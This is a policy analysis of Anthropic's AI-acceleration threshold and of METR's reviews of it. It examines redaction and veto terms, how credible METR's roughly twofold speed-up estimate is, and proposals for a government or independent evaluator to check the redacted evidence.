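Counting expected progress lets a company act before it has enough data for a firm measurement, but outsiders can hardly check what a company expects. Anthropic's policy already included expected progress in August, when a figure just below 2 gave the company good reason to ask whether it should expect more. Anthropic could make this part of the threshold testable by publishing a dated six-month forecast of its index, with an interval, and later comparing the forecast with the scores.

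Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious projects to protect its systems against the most capable attackers. It also plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, use AI to search them for security problems, and have at least one expert, disinterested outside party review its risk reports. A company that declares the threshold met a few months late may therefore also delay the outside review that could have caught the lateness.

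### What METR could publish

METR's agreements with AI companies changed during 2026. The table compares three of its projects.

| Project | What the companies could control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication entirely | No redactions and no veto |
| Assessment of four companies, February to March | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose | No important redactions beyond those METR noted |
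| November assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

For the February risk report, METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so readers might have noticed if none had appeared. It could also indicate any redactions. Anthropic had a general veto because the two were still trying out the process, but METR still hoped to end it. Veto rights can distort a public record even if nobody uses them, because an evaluator may soften a criticism to make sure the review is published.

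The four-company project covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had no editorial control over the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR marked every redaction important to its conclusions.

For the November assessment, METR could also disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic had redacted. METR did so, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic left METR free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. The November report still contained less of the supporting evidence than the earlier ones, probably in part because METR had seen more information that was sensitive.

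Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of which uses of AI speed up research most would help competitors speed up theirs, and faster progress across the industry is the danger the threshold is meant to warn about. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the same redactions, since trade secrets are worth a great deal to a company that is about to sell shares. Outsiders cannot tell how much it would have removed without the commercial reason.

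METR had reasons to accept the terms. If it had refused, it would probably not have seen internal benchmark scores, training compute, forecasts and interviews in such detail, and the public would have had only Anthropic's statement of "not yet by a factor of 2". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having on these terms.

### Why access is not enough

Brinsa objects that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. Readers know that METR examined a large amount of private data and came to believe the speed-up was about twofold. That gives them a reason to believe it too, but they have to take METR's word for it.

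METR's testimony seems fairly credible. METR took no money from Anthropic, and its findings were less convenient for the company than the August report had been. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. However, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it, so another team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

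The redactions affect the claim about AI's share most. According to Cotra, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers cannot tell whether METR had already allowed for the extra experiment compute that Tadepalli describes. If it had, Tadepalli's correction counts that compute twice, but if it had not, METR's 80% may be far too high. An internal record of how much experiment compute grew might settle this quickly, but competitors would also like to see that figure.

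Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop research from accelerating further, such as a shortage of computing power. METR reported finding no clear bottleneck, but readers have almost no way to estimate how likely METR was to find one if it existed.

A government testing institute, or another evaluator that Anthropic had not chosen, could read the unredacted report without exposing the evidence to competitors. It could then publish whether it agreed with METR's estimate, its attribution to AI and its search for bottlenecks, and whether the redactions went further than Anthropic's stated reason required. Mowshowitz goes further and supports having the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and the company's other evidence.
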